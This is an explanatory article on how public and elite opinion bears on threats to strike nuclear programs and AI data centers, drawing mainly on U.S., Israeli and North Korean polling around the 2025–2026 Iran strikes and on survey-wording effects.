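# Public and elite support for military strikes on nuclear programs and AI data centers

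## How public support bears on a threat to bomb a program

Governments sometimes threaten to destroy a facility in another country because of what it might one day produce. The classic target is a uranium enrichment plant, which can produce reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. More recently, strategists have begun to discuss data centers where companies or states train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models as targets. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage or attack the projects. Uranium plants and AI data centers can both be weapons-relevant programs, meaning facilities or projects that could yield a weapon or a decisive military advantage but that nobody has used in an attack.

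A threat to bomb a nuclear program or an AI data center is awkward for a leader to justify to the public. Governments usually justify going to war by pointing to a provocation, an act by the target such as an invasion or a terrorist attack. Here the only provocation is the work itself, which has not hurt anyone. If voters think that is a poor reason to start bombing, the target may decide that the leader is bluffing. Leaders do sometimes carry out such threats, as the United States and Israel did when they attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026. There is a good deal of evidence on how much public support matters for strikes on nuclear programs, but very little for strikes on data centers.

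### From opinion to credibility

Opinion can affect a threat only by way of what the leader is likely to do and what the target expects. That makes a chain of three steps:

1. Citizens and elites (legislators, officials, military officers, party leaders) form a view of the strike.
2. Their view puts a political price on each of the leader's options. Striking against the public's wishes may cost votes. So may threatening and then doing nothing, a loss that political scientists call an audience cost.
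3. The target looks at those prices, along with everything else it knows, and estimates the chance that the leader will carry out the threat. That estimate is the threat's credibility.

A threat is credible in this sense if the target believes it, so a bluff can succeed, and a leader who fully intends to strike may not be believed.

High public support should strengthen a threat to bomb a program, because it lowers the political risk of striking and probably raises the risk of backing down. But a president in a final term may not care about votes. The threatened government may have a poor grasp of public opinion in the country making the threat, or notice only the polls it likes. And a raid that lasts one night may be over before most people have a view of it.

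There is decent evidence that public opinion affects a leader's choice about using force. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) describes an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament considered an imagined crisis and received randomly varied information about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when they read that the public favored it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public. The same researchers asked citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between hypothetical parties and candidates. Security policy affected those choices as much as economic and religious policy did, so the politicians' worry has some basis. However, the legislators were responding to an imagined crisis, and a head of government with an intelligence briefing and little time left to act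 may decide differently.

### Preventive and preemptive strikes

A preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that may arise later, when the target is not about to attack, while a preemptive strike hits an opponent believed to be about to attack. The Royal Australian Air Force makes a similar distinction: prevention aims to keep an adversary from acquiring a capability, while preemption responds to an obvious threat of attack.

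Israel has carried out textbook examples of both preventive and preemptive strikes. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. This was a preventive strike, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and the Israeli government wanted to make sure it never got one. In June 1967 Israel bombed Egypt's airfields after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Most textbooks call this preemption, though historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to attack. The attacker decides for itself whether a threat is imminent, and it has a strong incentive to say so because preemption is much easier to defend legally and morally. A pollster who calls the bombing of a uranium plant "preemptive" therefore gives respondents a reason to support it.

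Strikes on a uranium plant or an AI training run would nearly always be preventive, but the most prominent recent threat against data centers was retaliatory. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook 2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the chief of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened in late November 2026 to hit U.S.-linked data centers in the Middle East if Washington ordered new strikes on Iran. Rezaei spoke of the damage to American investments and wealth, and did not object to any particular AI model. Data centers have become military targets, but this episode provides little evidence about whether a public would support bombing one because of what its owners were building inside.

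### Why nuclear programs come closest

Pollsters have asked about strikes on nuclear programs for decades, and AI programs seem to pose much the same strategic problem. A rival is working toward a capability that could shift the balance of power, the work also has peaceful uses, and the chance to stop it shrinks with time. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied the theory of preventive war to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, and thought a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The Iranian case is somewhat similar, since nuclear-armed states are trying to keep another state from getting nuclear weapons.

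Four differences could spoil the comparison.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections of their nuclear material. If one of them violates the treaty, an attacker can at least cite the violation. No comparable treaty forbids a state to train a powerful AI model.

**Civilian use.** Enriched uranium fuels power stations, but data centers run many everyday services. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The software company Salesforce lost both of its UAE data centers on the first day of the war, according to Stan's *UAE minister* (2026). How people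 feel about a data center also depends on what they think it is for. In an August 2026 survey of 2,007 U.S. adults, described in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), a majority supported building data centers when the question gave online banking as the purpose.

Nuclear facilities and AI data centers are both large and hard to hide. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purporting to show the site of Stargate UAE, a huge AI complex near an air base outside Abu Dhabi. The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it. The Straits Times reported that Emirati officials have since considered spreading the wider campus across the country and putting some of it underground. According to Stan, the country's AI minister has said it will stop advertising where its data centers are. Even when a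 data center's location is known, a satellite picture does not show which model the chips are training, whereas inspectors can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched.

**Familiarity.** American voters have heard about Iran's nuclear program for more than twenty years, but Gallup first asked them about data center construction in March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents opposed a center in their own area, including 48% of all respondents who were strongly opposed. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) notes that voters in the November midterms backed all but one of 41 local ballot measures on restricting AI data centers. It also collects social media posts inviting Iran to bomb the writers' local data center, but these are jokes from people who chose to post them and don't measure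 public opinion. The experimental work is also about local development. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* surveyed more than 3,200 adults and tested which investments by tech companies they would prefer. Voters know data centers as a planning dispute, and opposing one nearby doesn't imply support for bombing one abroad.

### How to read a poll about military force

A pollster interviews a sample and infers what the whole population thinks. Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by chance, and the margin of error describes how much. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

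1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at one half and *n* at 1,067, this comes to 3 percentage points. If 50% of such a sample support a strike, the true figure probably lies between 47% and 53%. The margin widens as the sample shrinks. A subgroup of 160 people has a margin of about 8 points, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, so figures for young people or for one region are less reliable than those for the full sample. Comparing two polls also requires a wider margin than either poll has alone, because chance can shift their results in opposite directions.

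Polling error comes not only from chance but also from people who never answer surveys, misread the question or misreport their views. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) estimates that the average total error is closer to twice the published margin. It also says that polls whose respondents sign themselves up online may have errors twice as large, on average, as polls built on random samples. A gap of two or three points between polls is therefore too small to be worth explaining.

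The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of U.S. adults oppose new data centers in their area, up 12 points from February and March 2026. The earlier figure was therefore about 49%, while Gallup found 71% in roughly the same weeks. That gap of about 22 points is too large to be sampling error between two national surveys of ordinary size, so it must come from differences in the questions, the answer options or how respondents were recruited.

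Iraq is the best-documented case of wording effects on support for military force. Pew Research Center's *Public Struggles with Possible War in Iraq* (2003) compares eight national polls from January 2003, two months before the invasion. Support ranged from 68%, when Pew asked about "taking military action" to end Saddam Hussein's rule, to 52%, when Gallup asked about "invading Iraq with U.S. ground troops". When Pew asked a separate group its question with the added clause "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", support was 43%. Each group had about 600 people, so the margin of error on the 25-point difference is only about 5 points.

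The stated reason for attacking mattered even more. If inspectors found that Iraq was hiding nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, 76% of respondents would have considered it a reason for military action. If inspectors found no weapons but did find the ability to make them, 46% would have. If they found no program but Iraq could not prove that it had none, 29% would have. A weapons-relevant program is an ability to make something, so 46% is the most relevant figure here, though it comes from one country at one tense moment.

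A question can also contain a hidden premise. In an earlier Pew survey, 58% said it was more important to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, "even if it means taking military action", than to avoid a conflict. The American Conservative's *U.S. Public Support for Attacking Iran Much Weaker Than It Appears* objected that this wording assumes military action can prevent an Iranian bomb. Neither answer fits well for someone who expects bombing only to delay the program or to harden Iran's resolve.

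#### Polls and survey experiments

In an ordinary poll, everyone answers the same question, and the result shows how many people agreed with that wording that week. It does little to explain why they agreed, because supporters of a strike may differ from opponents in party, age, religion and news diet all at once.

A survey experiment randomly gives respondents different versions of a scenario or question. Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, the researcher can attribute differences in their answers to the wording. Respondents usually read a vignette, a short invented scenario in which one or two details vary between groups. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks 2013) reports experiments of this type in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some respondents considered military strikes against a democracy, and others considered strikes against an otherwise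 identical autocracy. Support was substantially lower when the target was a democracy, mainly because people saw democracies as less threatening and thought attacking them was more immoral. Expectations of cost or failure explained much less of the difference.

Respondents in these experiments react to a hypothetical scenario. An experiment can show how many points a detail adds to support, but the overall level of support depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the rest of the scenario. In a real crisis, politicians also argue on television about the details that the scenario holds fixed.

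#### Hypothetical strikes and real ones

Before a strike, respondents have to imagine the casualties, the allies and the outcome. Afterwards much of that is known, and leaders they trust have taken sides. Polling on Iraq changed greatly once the war began. Nearly all the major polls then found support in the 70% range regardless of wording, according to Pew Research Center's *Polls in Close Agreement on Public Views of War*, and the sixteen-point spread of January had mostly disappeared.

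The 2026 strikes on Iran did not produce a surge in support on the Iraqi scale. *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* (Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,018 adults that was already under way when the first strikes fell on February 28. Support for airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities was 49% among those who answered before the strikes and 50% among those who answered after. A small increase is still possible, since splitting a sample of that size in two leaves a margin of error of at least 6 points on the comparison. Wording still mattered during the war. A CNN poll taken over nearly the same days found 41% approval for the decision "to take military action in Iran".

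A target trying to judge whether a strike would hurt a leader politically has to guess what the public will think afterward, because polls taken beforehand can only measure reactions to a hypothetical strike. Polls taken soon after a strike can also mislead, since shifts in opinion after a dramatic event are sometimes short-lived. Only polls from weeks or months later can show whether support has lasted.

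## What polls show about striking Iran's nuclear facilities

American aircraft have bombed Iran in two campaigns. On June 21, 2025, in the second week of a war between Israel and Iran, B-2 bombers hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire two days later. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger air war, and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

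The second war is still going on, though some accounts from mid-2026 treat it as over. On June 17 Trump signed an initial agreement that called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived American sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Turse's *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* (2026) reported the collapse of a ceasefire three weeks later. By late November talks had stalled and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). On December 5, PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) still described a war with no end in sight.

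Most poll questions since February 28 have been about an unfinished war that has gone far beyond nuclear sites. People can oppose that war and still favor bombing an enrichment plant, so the most useful polls here ask about nuclear sites separately.

### Support in principle and support for striking Iran

Before the United States bombed Iran, pollsters could ask only about goals and hypothetical force, and the answers sounded hawkish. In a Pew poll, 58% favored stopping Iran from getting a nuclear bomb "even if it means taking military action." The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which regularly surveys Americans on foreign policy, asked more generally about using U.S. troops to stop another country from obtaining nuclear weapons, and 72% supported doing so in principle.

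Support was much lower when the Council asked about Iran itself. Smeltz and colleagues report that in the survey that began before the first strikes of 2026 and ended after them, 49% supported airstrikes against Iran's nuclear facilities and 45% opposed them. About 40% supported using troops to destroy the facilities, and 55% opposed it.

Support for using troops falls 32 points, from 72% in principle to 40% in Iran. Comparing the 72% with the 49% who support airstrikes understates the drop, because airstrikes are usually more popular than troops.

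Most of the people who supported sending troops in principle but not in the Iranian case must have been Democrats and independents. Republicans make up roughly a third of American adults, so even if all of them backed troops in principle, about 58% of everyone else would have to agree for overall support to reach 72%. In the Iranian case, 73% of Democrats and 62% of independents opposed sending troops, while 66% of Republicans were in favor.

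The Council did not test why support fell, but other answers in the survey suggest some reasons. Most respondents (71%) thought U.S. military action was likely to lead to a broader regional conflict. Large majorities also supported alternatives to force, with 79% in favor of continued diplomacy and 75% in favor of tighter sanctions. The general question does not refer to a particular war or mention any alternative to force, and its wording implies that the troops would succeed in stopping the other country. Respondents who were asked about Iran in February 2026 also knew which president would be giving the orders.

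A single poll by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, shows the same gap between wanting to stop an Iranian bomb and supporting military action. AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone* (2026) describes a survey of 1,150 adults on March 19–23, 2026. Preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon was extremely or very important to 65% of them. Yet six in ten said the military action against Iran had gone too far, and only about a third favored airstrikes on military targets in Iran. The same people answered all of these questions, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap.

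Americans had also come to see Iran's program as less urgent. The share who called it a critical threat fell from 68% in 2010 to 51% in July 2025, and Smeltz and colleagues note that concern fell especially after the 2015 agreement that limited the program. The 2025 survey took place a few weeks after the American raid, so some respondents may have thought the raid had already dealt with the problem. In the 2026 survey, 31% said U.S. leaders were paying too little attention to Iran's nuclear program, compared with 72% who said the same about inflation.

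### How Republicans came to support the June 2025 raid

Telhami (2025), in *Only 30% of Americans Say U.S. Attack on Iran Made It Less*, reports that on the eve of Israel's attack, shortly before the June 2025 raid, most Democrats and most Republicans opposed American military action to end Iran's nuclear program. Some of Trump's best-known supporters were arguing loudly against joining what they saw as Israel's war.

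Republican opinion then changed within days. The polling firm YouGov was running a survey of 1,590 adults for *The Economist* from Friday, June 20, to Monday, June 23, and the bombing took place on the Saturday. The Washington Examiner's *Trump net approval hits lowest point of second term* gives approval of bombing Iranian nuclear facilities before and after the announcement:

| | Before | After |
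|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 34% | 70% |
| Independents | 11% | 25% |
| Democrats | 16% | 5% |

A sample that size includes only a few hundred people from each party, so the smaller changes are uncertain, but a 36-point jump is too large to be due to chance.

YouGov also published a comparison showing a larger rise in Republican support, from 23% to 69%, but those figures come from different questions. The 23% thought the U.S. military should get involved in the conflict between Israel and Iran, and the 69% approved of the bombing afterward. A Republican could consistently say no to the first question and yes to the second, since joining another country's war is a much bigger commitment than one night of bombing. The rise from 34% to 70% is the better measure because both figures are about bombing nuclear facilities.

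Even so, the raid never had majority support in these polls. If the three party groups were equal in size, overall approval in the table would be about 20% before the announcement and 33% after it. The later figure is close to the 35% approval YouGov found in a separate survey of 2,413 adults on June 21–22, in which 46% disapproved and 19% weren't sure.

News of the bombing took a day or so to reach everyone, and Republicans who had heard more about it were more likely to approve. Approval was 85% among those who had heard a lot, 68% among those who had heard a little, and 42% among those who had heard nothing, not far above the 34% from before the announcement. That is roughly what one would expect if Republicans came around as they learned that Trump had acted, which political scientists call following an elite cue. But the most committed partisans may also follow the news most closely,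 and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

Support for the raid varied among Republicans. In a larger YouGov survey of 8,364 adults on June 23–24, 92% of Republicans who wanted the United States to take an active part in world affairs approved of the raid, compared with only 51% of those who wanted it to stay out. Younger Republicans were also less supportive than older ones.

The raid was over quickly and no Americans died, which probably helped public support. Telhami thinks the ceasefire reassured critics who had feared a long war, and some of Trump's allies who had advised against the attack were soon praising him. Americans were less sure whether the bombing had worked. In a YouGov poll right after the raid, 59% said it had reduced Iran's capacity to make nuclear weapons by a little or a lot. A week later, Telhami's poll of 1,022 adults asked instead how the strikes had affected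 the likelihood that Iran would develop nuclear weapons. Thirty percent said they had made it less likely, and another 30% said more likely. Someone could reasonably believe that the strikes reduced Iran's capacity but made it more likely to develop nuclear weapons, since bombs can destroy centrifuges and also convince a government that it needs a deterrent.

Polls in mid-June 2025 showed that the president lacked support for a strike on Iran even within his own party. The polls were probably accurate at the time, but they were a poor guide to what Republicans would think a few days later.

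### "Attack", "military action" and "war"

In the week before the 2026 war, YouGov (2026) found that 27% of Americans supported using military force to attack Iran and 49% opposed it. A few days later, the Chicago Council found that 49% favored airstrikes on nuclear facilities. Both polls were national, and few people change their minds that fast, so much of the difference must come from how the pollsters asked the question.

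The table below compares six polls from late February and early March. The CNN and Fox News wordings come from *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026), a University of Maryland review of American polling on the war's first two months. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from Newser's *New Poll* (2026), and Smeltz and colleagues cite the *Washington Post* result. The last column leaves out people who gave no opinion.

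| Dates (2026) | Pollster | What respondents judged | Support | Oppose | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 20–23 | YouGov | Using military force to attack Iran | 27% | 49% | 36% |
| Feb 27–Mar 1 | Chicago Council | Airstrikes against Iran's nuclear facilities | 49% | 45% | 52% |
| Feb 28–Mar 1 | CNN | "the US decision to take military action in Iran" | 41% | 59% | 41% |
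| Feb 28–Mar 1 | Reuters/Ipsos | U.S. strikes on Iran | 27% | 43% | 39% |
| Feb 28–Mar 2 | Fox News | "the current U.S. military action" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mar 1 | *Washington Post* | "airstrikes against Iran" | 39% | 52% | 43% |

Some of the spread is just a matter of how many people were unsure. CNN's 41% and Reuters/Ipsos's 27% look far apart for the same weekend, but 29% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure and almost none of CNN's were. Among people with an opinion the two results are 41% and 39%. (This assumes that the undecided would have split like everyone else, which may be wrong, since they tend to follow the news less.)

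The nuclear target probably explains some of the remaining difference. The Chicago Council and the *Post* both asked about airstrikes, within days of each other, but the Council asked only about strikes on nuclear facilities. Support among people with an opinion was 9 points higher in the Council's survey. However, Fox News's result was also 9 points above CNN's, and their questions were nearly identical. The polling firms recruit respondents in different ways, which could by itself produce a difference of that size. The *Post*'s respondents, who answered on March 1, may also have heard news of American deaths.

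Ramsay and Gallagher's conclusion that "war" drew less support than any other term is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only YouGov used the word in its regular question, and it found 34% support for "the war with Iran" on April 7 and 31% on April 20. By then support had fallen in other polls too. YouGov had already found 35% support for "attacks on Iran" on March 17, so switching to "war" may have lowered support by one point or not at all.

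### Which reasons for striking do best

Telling people that a strike is aimed at a nuclear program seems to increase support for it. The Tyson Group polled 1,027 voters online on June 25–26, 2025, a few days after the raid. At first, most Republicans approved of the bombing, while most Democrats and independents did not. Support increased in all three groups when the pollster told respondents that the bombs had targeted only Iran's uranium enrichment, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. The firm's head, Ryan Tyson, took this to mean that voters become more supportive once they understand the strategic reason for a strike.

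The increase may have other explanations. From Axios's description, the same voters seem to have answered before and after hearing about the targets, so some may have given the answer the pollster seemed to expect. They also learned that the operation was small. Voters who had pictured a bombing campaign against Iranian cities might have been responding to the limited scale rather than the nuclear purpose. The Tyson Group had recently worked for Elon Musk's political committee when the committee was supporting Trump's re-election, which is another reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

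The same voters would support similar airstrikes in future by 50% to 33%, and 56% agreed that force is justified to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. But 75% thought the conflict could still escalate into a wider war despite the ceasefire.

A test from the other side of American politics points in a similar direction. In February 2026, shortly before the war, National Security Action, an advocacy group founded by former Obama administration officials, polled four scenarios with the research firm Grow Progress. National Security Action's *New Polling* gives net support for each, meaning the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed:

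- A limited strike tied to nuclear negotiations had net support of −4.
- A sweeping operation to change Iran's regime had −11.
- Using force to protect Iranian protesters had −13.
- Sending ground troops had −27.

Fewer than four in ten respondents supported even the limited strike, although it was described as having a clear goal and a good outcome. The group opposed a broader war and wanted to show that the public did too. Its release gives no sample size. Still, the Tyson Group and National Security Action had opposite political leanings, and both found that Americans are most receptive to a narrow strike connected to the nuclear program.

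The four scenarios differed in method and scale as well as justification. One was defined by the use of ground troops rather than a reason for fighting, and the regime-change scenario was a much bigger operation than the limited strike. Two other polls suggest that regime change isn't unpopular as a goal. In YouGov's late February poll, 29% supported and 39% opposed using force to overthrow Khamenei, while 27% supported and 49% opposed attacking Iran. In CNN's poll at the start of the war, 44% favored trying to overthrow the Iranian government and 41% approved of the military action. The size of the operation may therefore have mattered more in National Security Action's test than the reason for it.

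### Why no majority rallied behind the 2026 war

Wars often bring a rally effect, a brief rise in support for a leader when a military crisis begins. Ramsay and Gallagher list some American cases. Jimmy Carter's approval rose by 26 points after Iranian students seized the U.S. embassy in Tehran in 1979. George H. W. Bush gained about 30 points with the quick victory over Iraq in 1991, and George W. Bush gained 39 after the attacks of September 11, 2001, reaching 90%.

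Trump gained nothing comparable from either campaign. His average approval rating leveled off at around 44% for a few months after the June 2025 raid. It was 41% just before the 2026 war, and 39% by April 7, when the governments announced a two-week ceasefire. Tariffs, immigration enforcement and other issues also affected his rating during this period, so it is a crude measure of how people felt about the war.

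Support for the war itself started below half in almost every poll and fell further after the first week. Ramsay and Gallagher find nearly all the later approval figures in the 30s. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,001 adults on June 1–15 that asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of this U.S. military action against Iran?" In that poll, 34% approved and 63% disapproved.

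Republicans may have rallied slightly behind the strikes. The two polls with the most undecided respondents both show overall support rising at first. Reuters/Ipsos found 27% approval in the opening weekend, and an Ipsos poll two weeks later found 38%. YouGov found 27% support before the war and 35% in mid-March. The rise isn't certain, because the questions weren't identical and the Chicago Council saw no change when the bombing began, but it fits with the party figures. KSL's *Just 1 in 4 Americans say they back US strikes on Iran* reports that 55% of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos weekend poll approved of the strikes and 13% disapproved, which leaves about a third undecided. By June, 79% of Republicans approved in Gallup's poll, compared with 26% of independents and 8% of Democrats.

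Before the June 2025 raid, 34% of Republicans approved of bombing Iran's nuclear sites. In the week before the 2026 war, 58% already supported attacking Iran, which left fewer Republicans to persuade. Because Republicans alone can't produce a national majority, a substantial rally in public support would have needed independents and at least some Democrats.

#### An attack without an imminent threat

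Part of the explanation may be that Iran hadn't just done anything to the United States. In a Quinnipiac poll of registered voters on March 6–8, 59% said Iran had not posed an "imminent military threat". Most Americans still considered Iran dangerous. In the Fox News poll, 61% agreed that it was "a real national security threat", and in a Marist poll on March 2–4, 44% called it a major threat, 40% a minor one and 15% no threat. So to a large share of the public, this was a preventive war against a dangerous country that wasn't about to attack. The three famous rallies came after the other side had seized an embassy, invaded Kuwait or killed thousands of people in American cities.

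The administration had also done little to prepare the public. The government argued for the Iraq war for months before it began, but the 2026 attack was a surprise. A week into it, 62% told Quinnipiac that the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. Trump's claim that the 2025 raid had "obliterated" Iran's program made the nuclear argument harder to make. When Fox News asked about that raid at the start of the new war, 30% called it mostly a success, 31% called it mostly a failure, and 37% said it was too soon to tell. Only 27% told CNN that the United States had made enough of an effort at diplomacy before attacking, though a third weren't sure.

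Most people also expected a long war from the start. In CNN's opening-weekend poll, 56% thought a long-term military conflict was likely, and about a week later 71% told Quinnipiac that the fighting would last months or longer. A long war is very different from a raid that ends in a ceasefire two days later. American casualties could have lowered support further. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% of Republicans said they would be less likely to support the campaign if it led to U.S. troops being killed or injured.

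Opponents of the war outnumbered supporters in nearly every poll from its first days, before drivers had felt much of the effect of higher gas prices. Prices rose after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the Gulf's oil. News stories often attribute the war's unpopularity to the increase, which surely added to it.

This evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the lack of an imminent threat was the cause. Distrust of Trump could also lead people to say that the threat wasn't imminent, that he has no plan, and that the war will drag on. In March, AP-NORC asked how much people trusted Trump on nuclear weapons, military force abroad and relations with other countries, and 26% or 27% had a lot of trust in him on each. Ramsay and Gallagher suspect that respondents were judging Trump overall. If so, the 59% figure partly measures dislike of Trump, and a more popular president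 might have convinced more people that the same evidence showed an imminent threat.

#### How support changed after the first months

By late July, about one in three Americans supported the war, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,248 adults reported in FOX 29's *1 in 3 Americans support Iran war, new poll shows* (2026). In the same poll, 69%, including four in ten Republicans, said Trump had not clearly outlined the war's goals. The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* reports that support had stayed below 40% in every Reuters/Ipsos poll since February, compared with around 70% early in the Iraq war and 90% early in the war in Afghanistan. In July, 30% supported the war and 60% opposed it, the war's worst result in a Quinnipiac poll so far.

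After the Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, 71% of Americans wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the Iran war, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll (Lange 2026, *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*).

By then, the wish to end the war had made some people less willing to keep fighting to prevent an Iranian bomb. In a CBS/YouGov poll on April 17–20, 70% wanted a deal to end the war as quickly as possible. The pollster then asked everyone who hadn't rejected such a deal whether they would accept one now even if Iran kept its enriched uranium. Of the full sample, 35% said yes, 24% said no and 30% weren't sure. Many of those who said yes would presumably still say that preventing an Iranian bomb is important.

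### Why Israelis came to support strikes

In 2012, when Benjamin Netanyahu's government was openly considering an attack on Iran's nuclear sites, polls found that most Israelis opposed attacking without American backing. In June 2025 and in 2026, surveys by the Israel Democracy Institute and the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), two Israeli research centers, found majorities in favor of the strikes. Support came overwhelmingly from Jewish Israelis, while most Arab citizens opposed the strikes.

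In between, Hamas, which Iran has long armed and funded, attacked Israel in October 2023, and Iran twice fired large numbers of missiles at Israel from its own territory in 2024. After that, few Jewish Israelis would have seen an attack on Iran as unprovoked. Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, the Iranian ally in Lebanon whose rockets were a main reason to fear retaliation in 2012. The United States also joined in both times, although in 2025 only after Israel had been bombing for more than a week.

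Many Americans thought that attacking Iran served Israel more than the United States. In June 2025, 30% told Telhami that the U.S. strikes mostly advanced Israel's interests, while 21% said America's. In a March 2026 poll for the Institute for Middle East Understanding, a pro-Palestinian group, 56% said that launching a war against Iran benefited Israel more than the United States. Support for the 2025 strikes also varied with people's sympathies. In YouGov's June survey, 81% of Americans who sympathized more with the Israelis than the Palestinians approved of the strikes, compared with 9% of those who sympathized more with the Palestinians.

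The Israeli polls don't show how much the events of 2023 and 2024 changed public opinion before the bombing began. The 2012 polls asked about a hypothetical attack that Israel might have to carry out alone. The later polls were taken while Israel was bombing Iran and Iranian missiles were falling on Israeli cities, when a rally effect would be strongest.

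## North Korea and the effect of expected retaliation

North Korea can do far more damage to an attacker's allies than Iran can. Seoul is 35 miles from the border. Ipsos' *Majority of Americans Don't Understand the Presidential Procedure for a Nuclear Strike* (2017) cites an expert estimate that North Korea could kill 300,000 people in South Korea within 48 hours with conventional weapons alone. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and its first missiles able to reach the American mainland in 2017.

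Polls on North Korea are generally consistent with the idea that fear of retaliation makes people less willing to support a preventive strike. In summer 2017, 75% of Americans called North Korea's nuclear program a critical threat, but only 40% favored airstrikes on its nuclear facilities, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *North Korea Now Seen as Top Threat Facing United States* (2017). In the Council's 2026 survey, 49% supported airstrikes on Iran's facilities, although fewer Americans saw Iran's program as a critical threat. However, the two surveys are almost nine years apart, and the countries differ in other ways.

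### Force as a last resort and striking first

American support for using force against North Korea has long been low by historical standards. The political scientist Richard Eichenberg found that support for using force to keep North Korea from getting nuclear weapons averaged 45% across 41 surveys from 1993 to 2003. That ranked 17th among the 23 situations he studied, according to Newswise's *Polls Show Americans Oppose Using Force Against N. Korea* (2006). Support for using force against Iraq averaged about 65 to 70%. Eichenberg suspected that memories of the Korean War explained the difference.

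The average combines quite different questions. Some are about using force as a last resort, and others are about striking now. Gallup and CNN have both asked about military action as a last resort, if economic and diplomatic efforts fail to achieve American goals. Gallup (2017) found 47% in favor in January 2003, soon after North Korea revealed a secret nuclear program, and 58% in September 2017. CNN found 40% in October 2006, days after the first nuclear test.

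So support was highest when North Korea was most dangerous, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of retaliation reduced support. The rise since 2003 came from Republicans (59% to 82%) and independents (41% to 56%), while support among Democrats fell from 41% to 37%. Gallup suggested that Republicans might be echoing Trump, who had just promised to meet North Korean threats with "fire and fury". The share of Americans who thought economic and diplomatic efforts could resolve the situation also fell, from 72% to 50%.

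In a September 2017 Gallup poll, 58% of Americans favored attacking North Korea when asked to assume that everything else had failed. Half of those polled thought it had not, so the 58% overstates how many wanted to attack at the time. Another 45% thought peaceful means could not work, and three quarters of that group, or about 34% of all adults, favored force as a last resort.

Other questions from 2017 produced a huge range of answers. The table adds results from the Marist Poll's *Americans Oppose Military Action Against North Korea* (2017) and from Washington Post-ABC News (2017). The CNN result comes from Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *What Do Americans Really Think About Conflict with Nuclear North Korea?*, and the Quinnipiac result from iMediaEthics' *Do nearly half of Republicans want war with North Korea?*

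| Date (2017) | Pollster | What respondents judged | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 6–10 | Gallup | Military action if economic and diplomatic efforts fail | 58% |
| August | CNN | Military action in response to weapons that could reach the U.S. mainland | 50% |
| Sep 11–12 | Ipsos | Targeted first strikes on the nuclear program, even if thousands might die | 41% |
| Jun 27–Jul 19 | Chicago Council | Airstrikes on nuclear production facilities | 40% |
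| Sep 18–21 | Washington Post-ABC News | Bombing military targets to get North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons | 39% |
| Early October | Quinnipiac | "a preemptive strike on North Korea" | 26% |
| Sep 18–21 | Washington Post-ABC News | Striking first, rather than only if North Korea attacks | 23% |
| August | Marist Poll | Airstrikes, as one choice among several | 11% |

Support for strikes was lowest when respondents could choose an alternative. When Marist offered several options, 76% chose either direct negotiation or getting China to use its influence. *Americans Favor Diplomacy With North Korea, Not Military Action* (Gallup, 2006) reports a similar result after missile tests in July 2006, when 72% chose diplomacy and sanctions and 9% chose airstrikes. Within the Post-ABC poll, 39% supported bombing North Korea to make it disarm, but only 23% wanted to strike first when the alternative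 was to wait for an attack, even though the bombing would also be a first strike.

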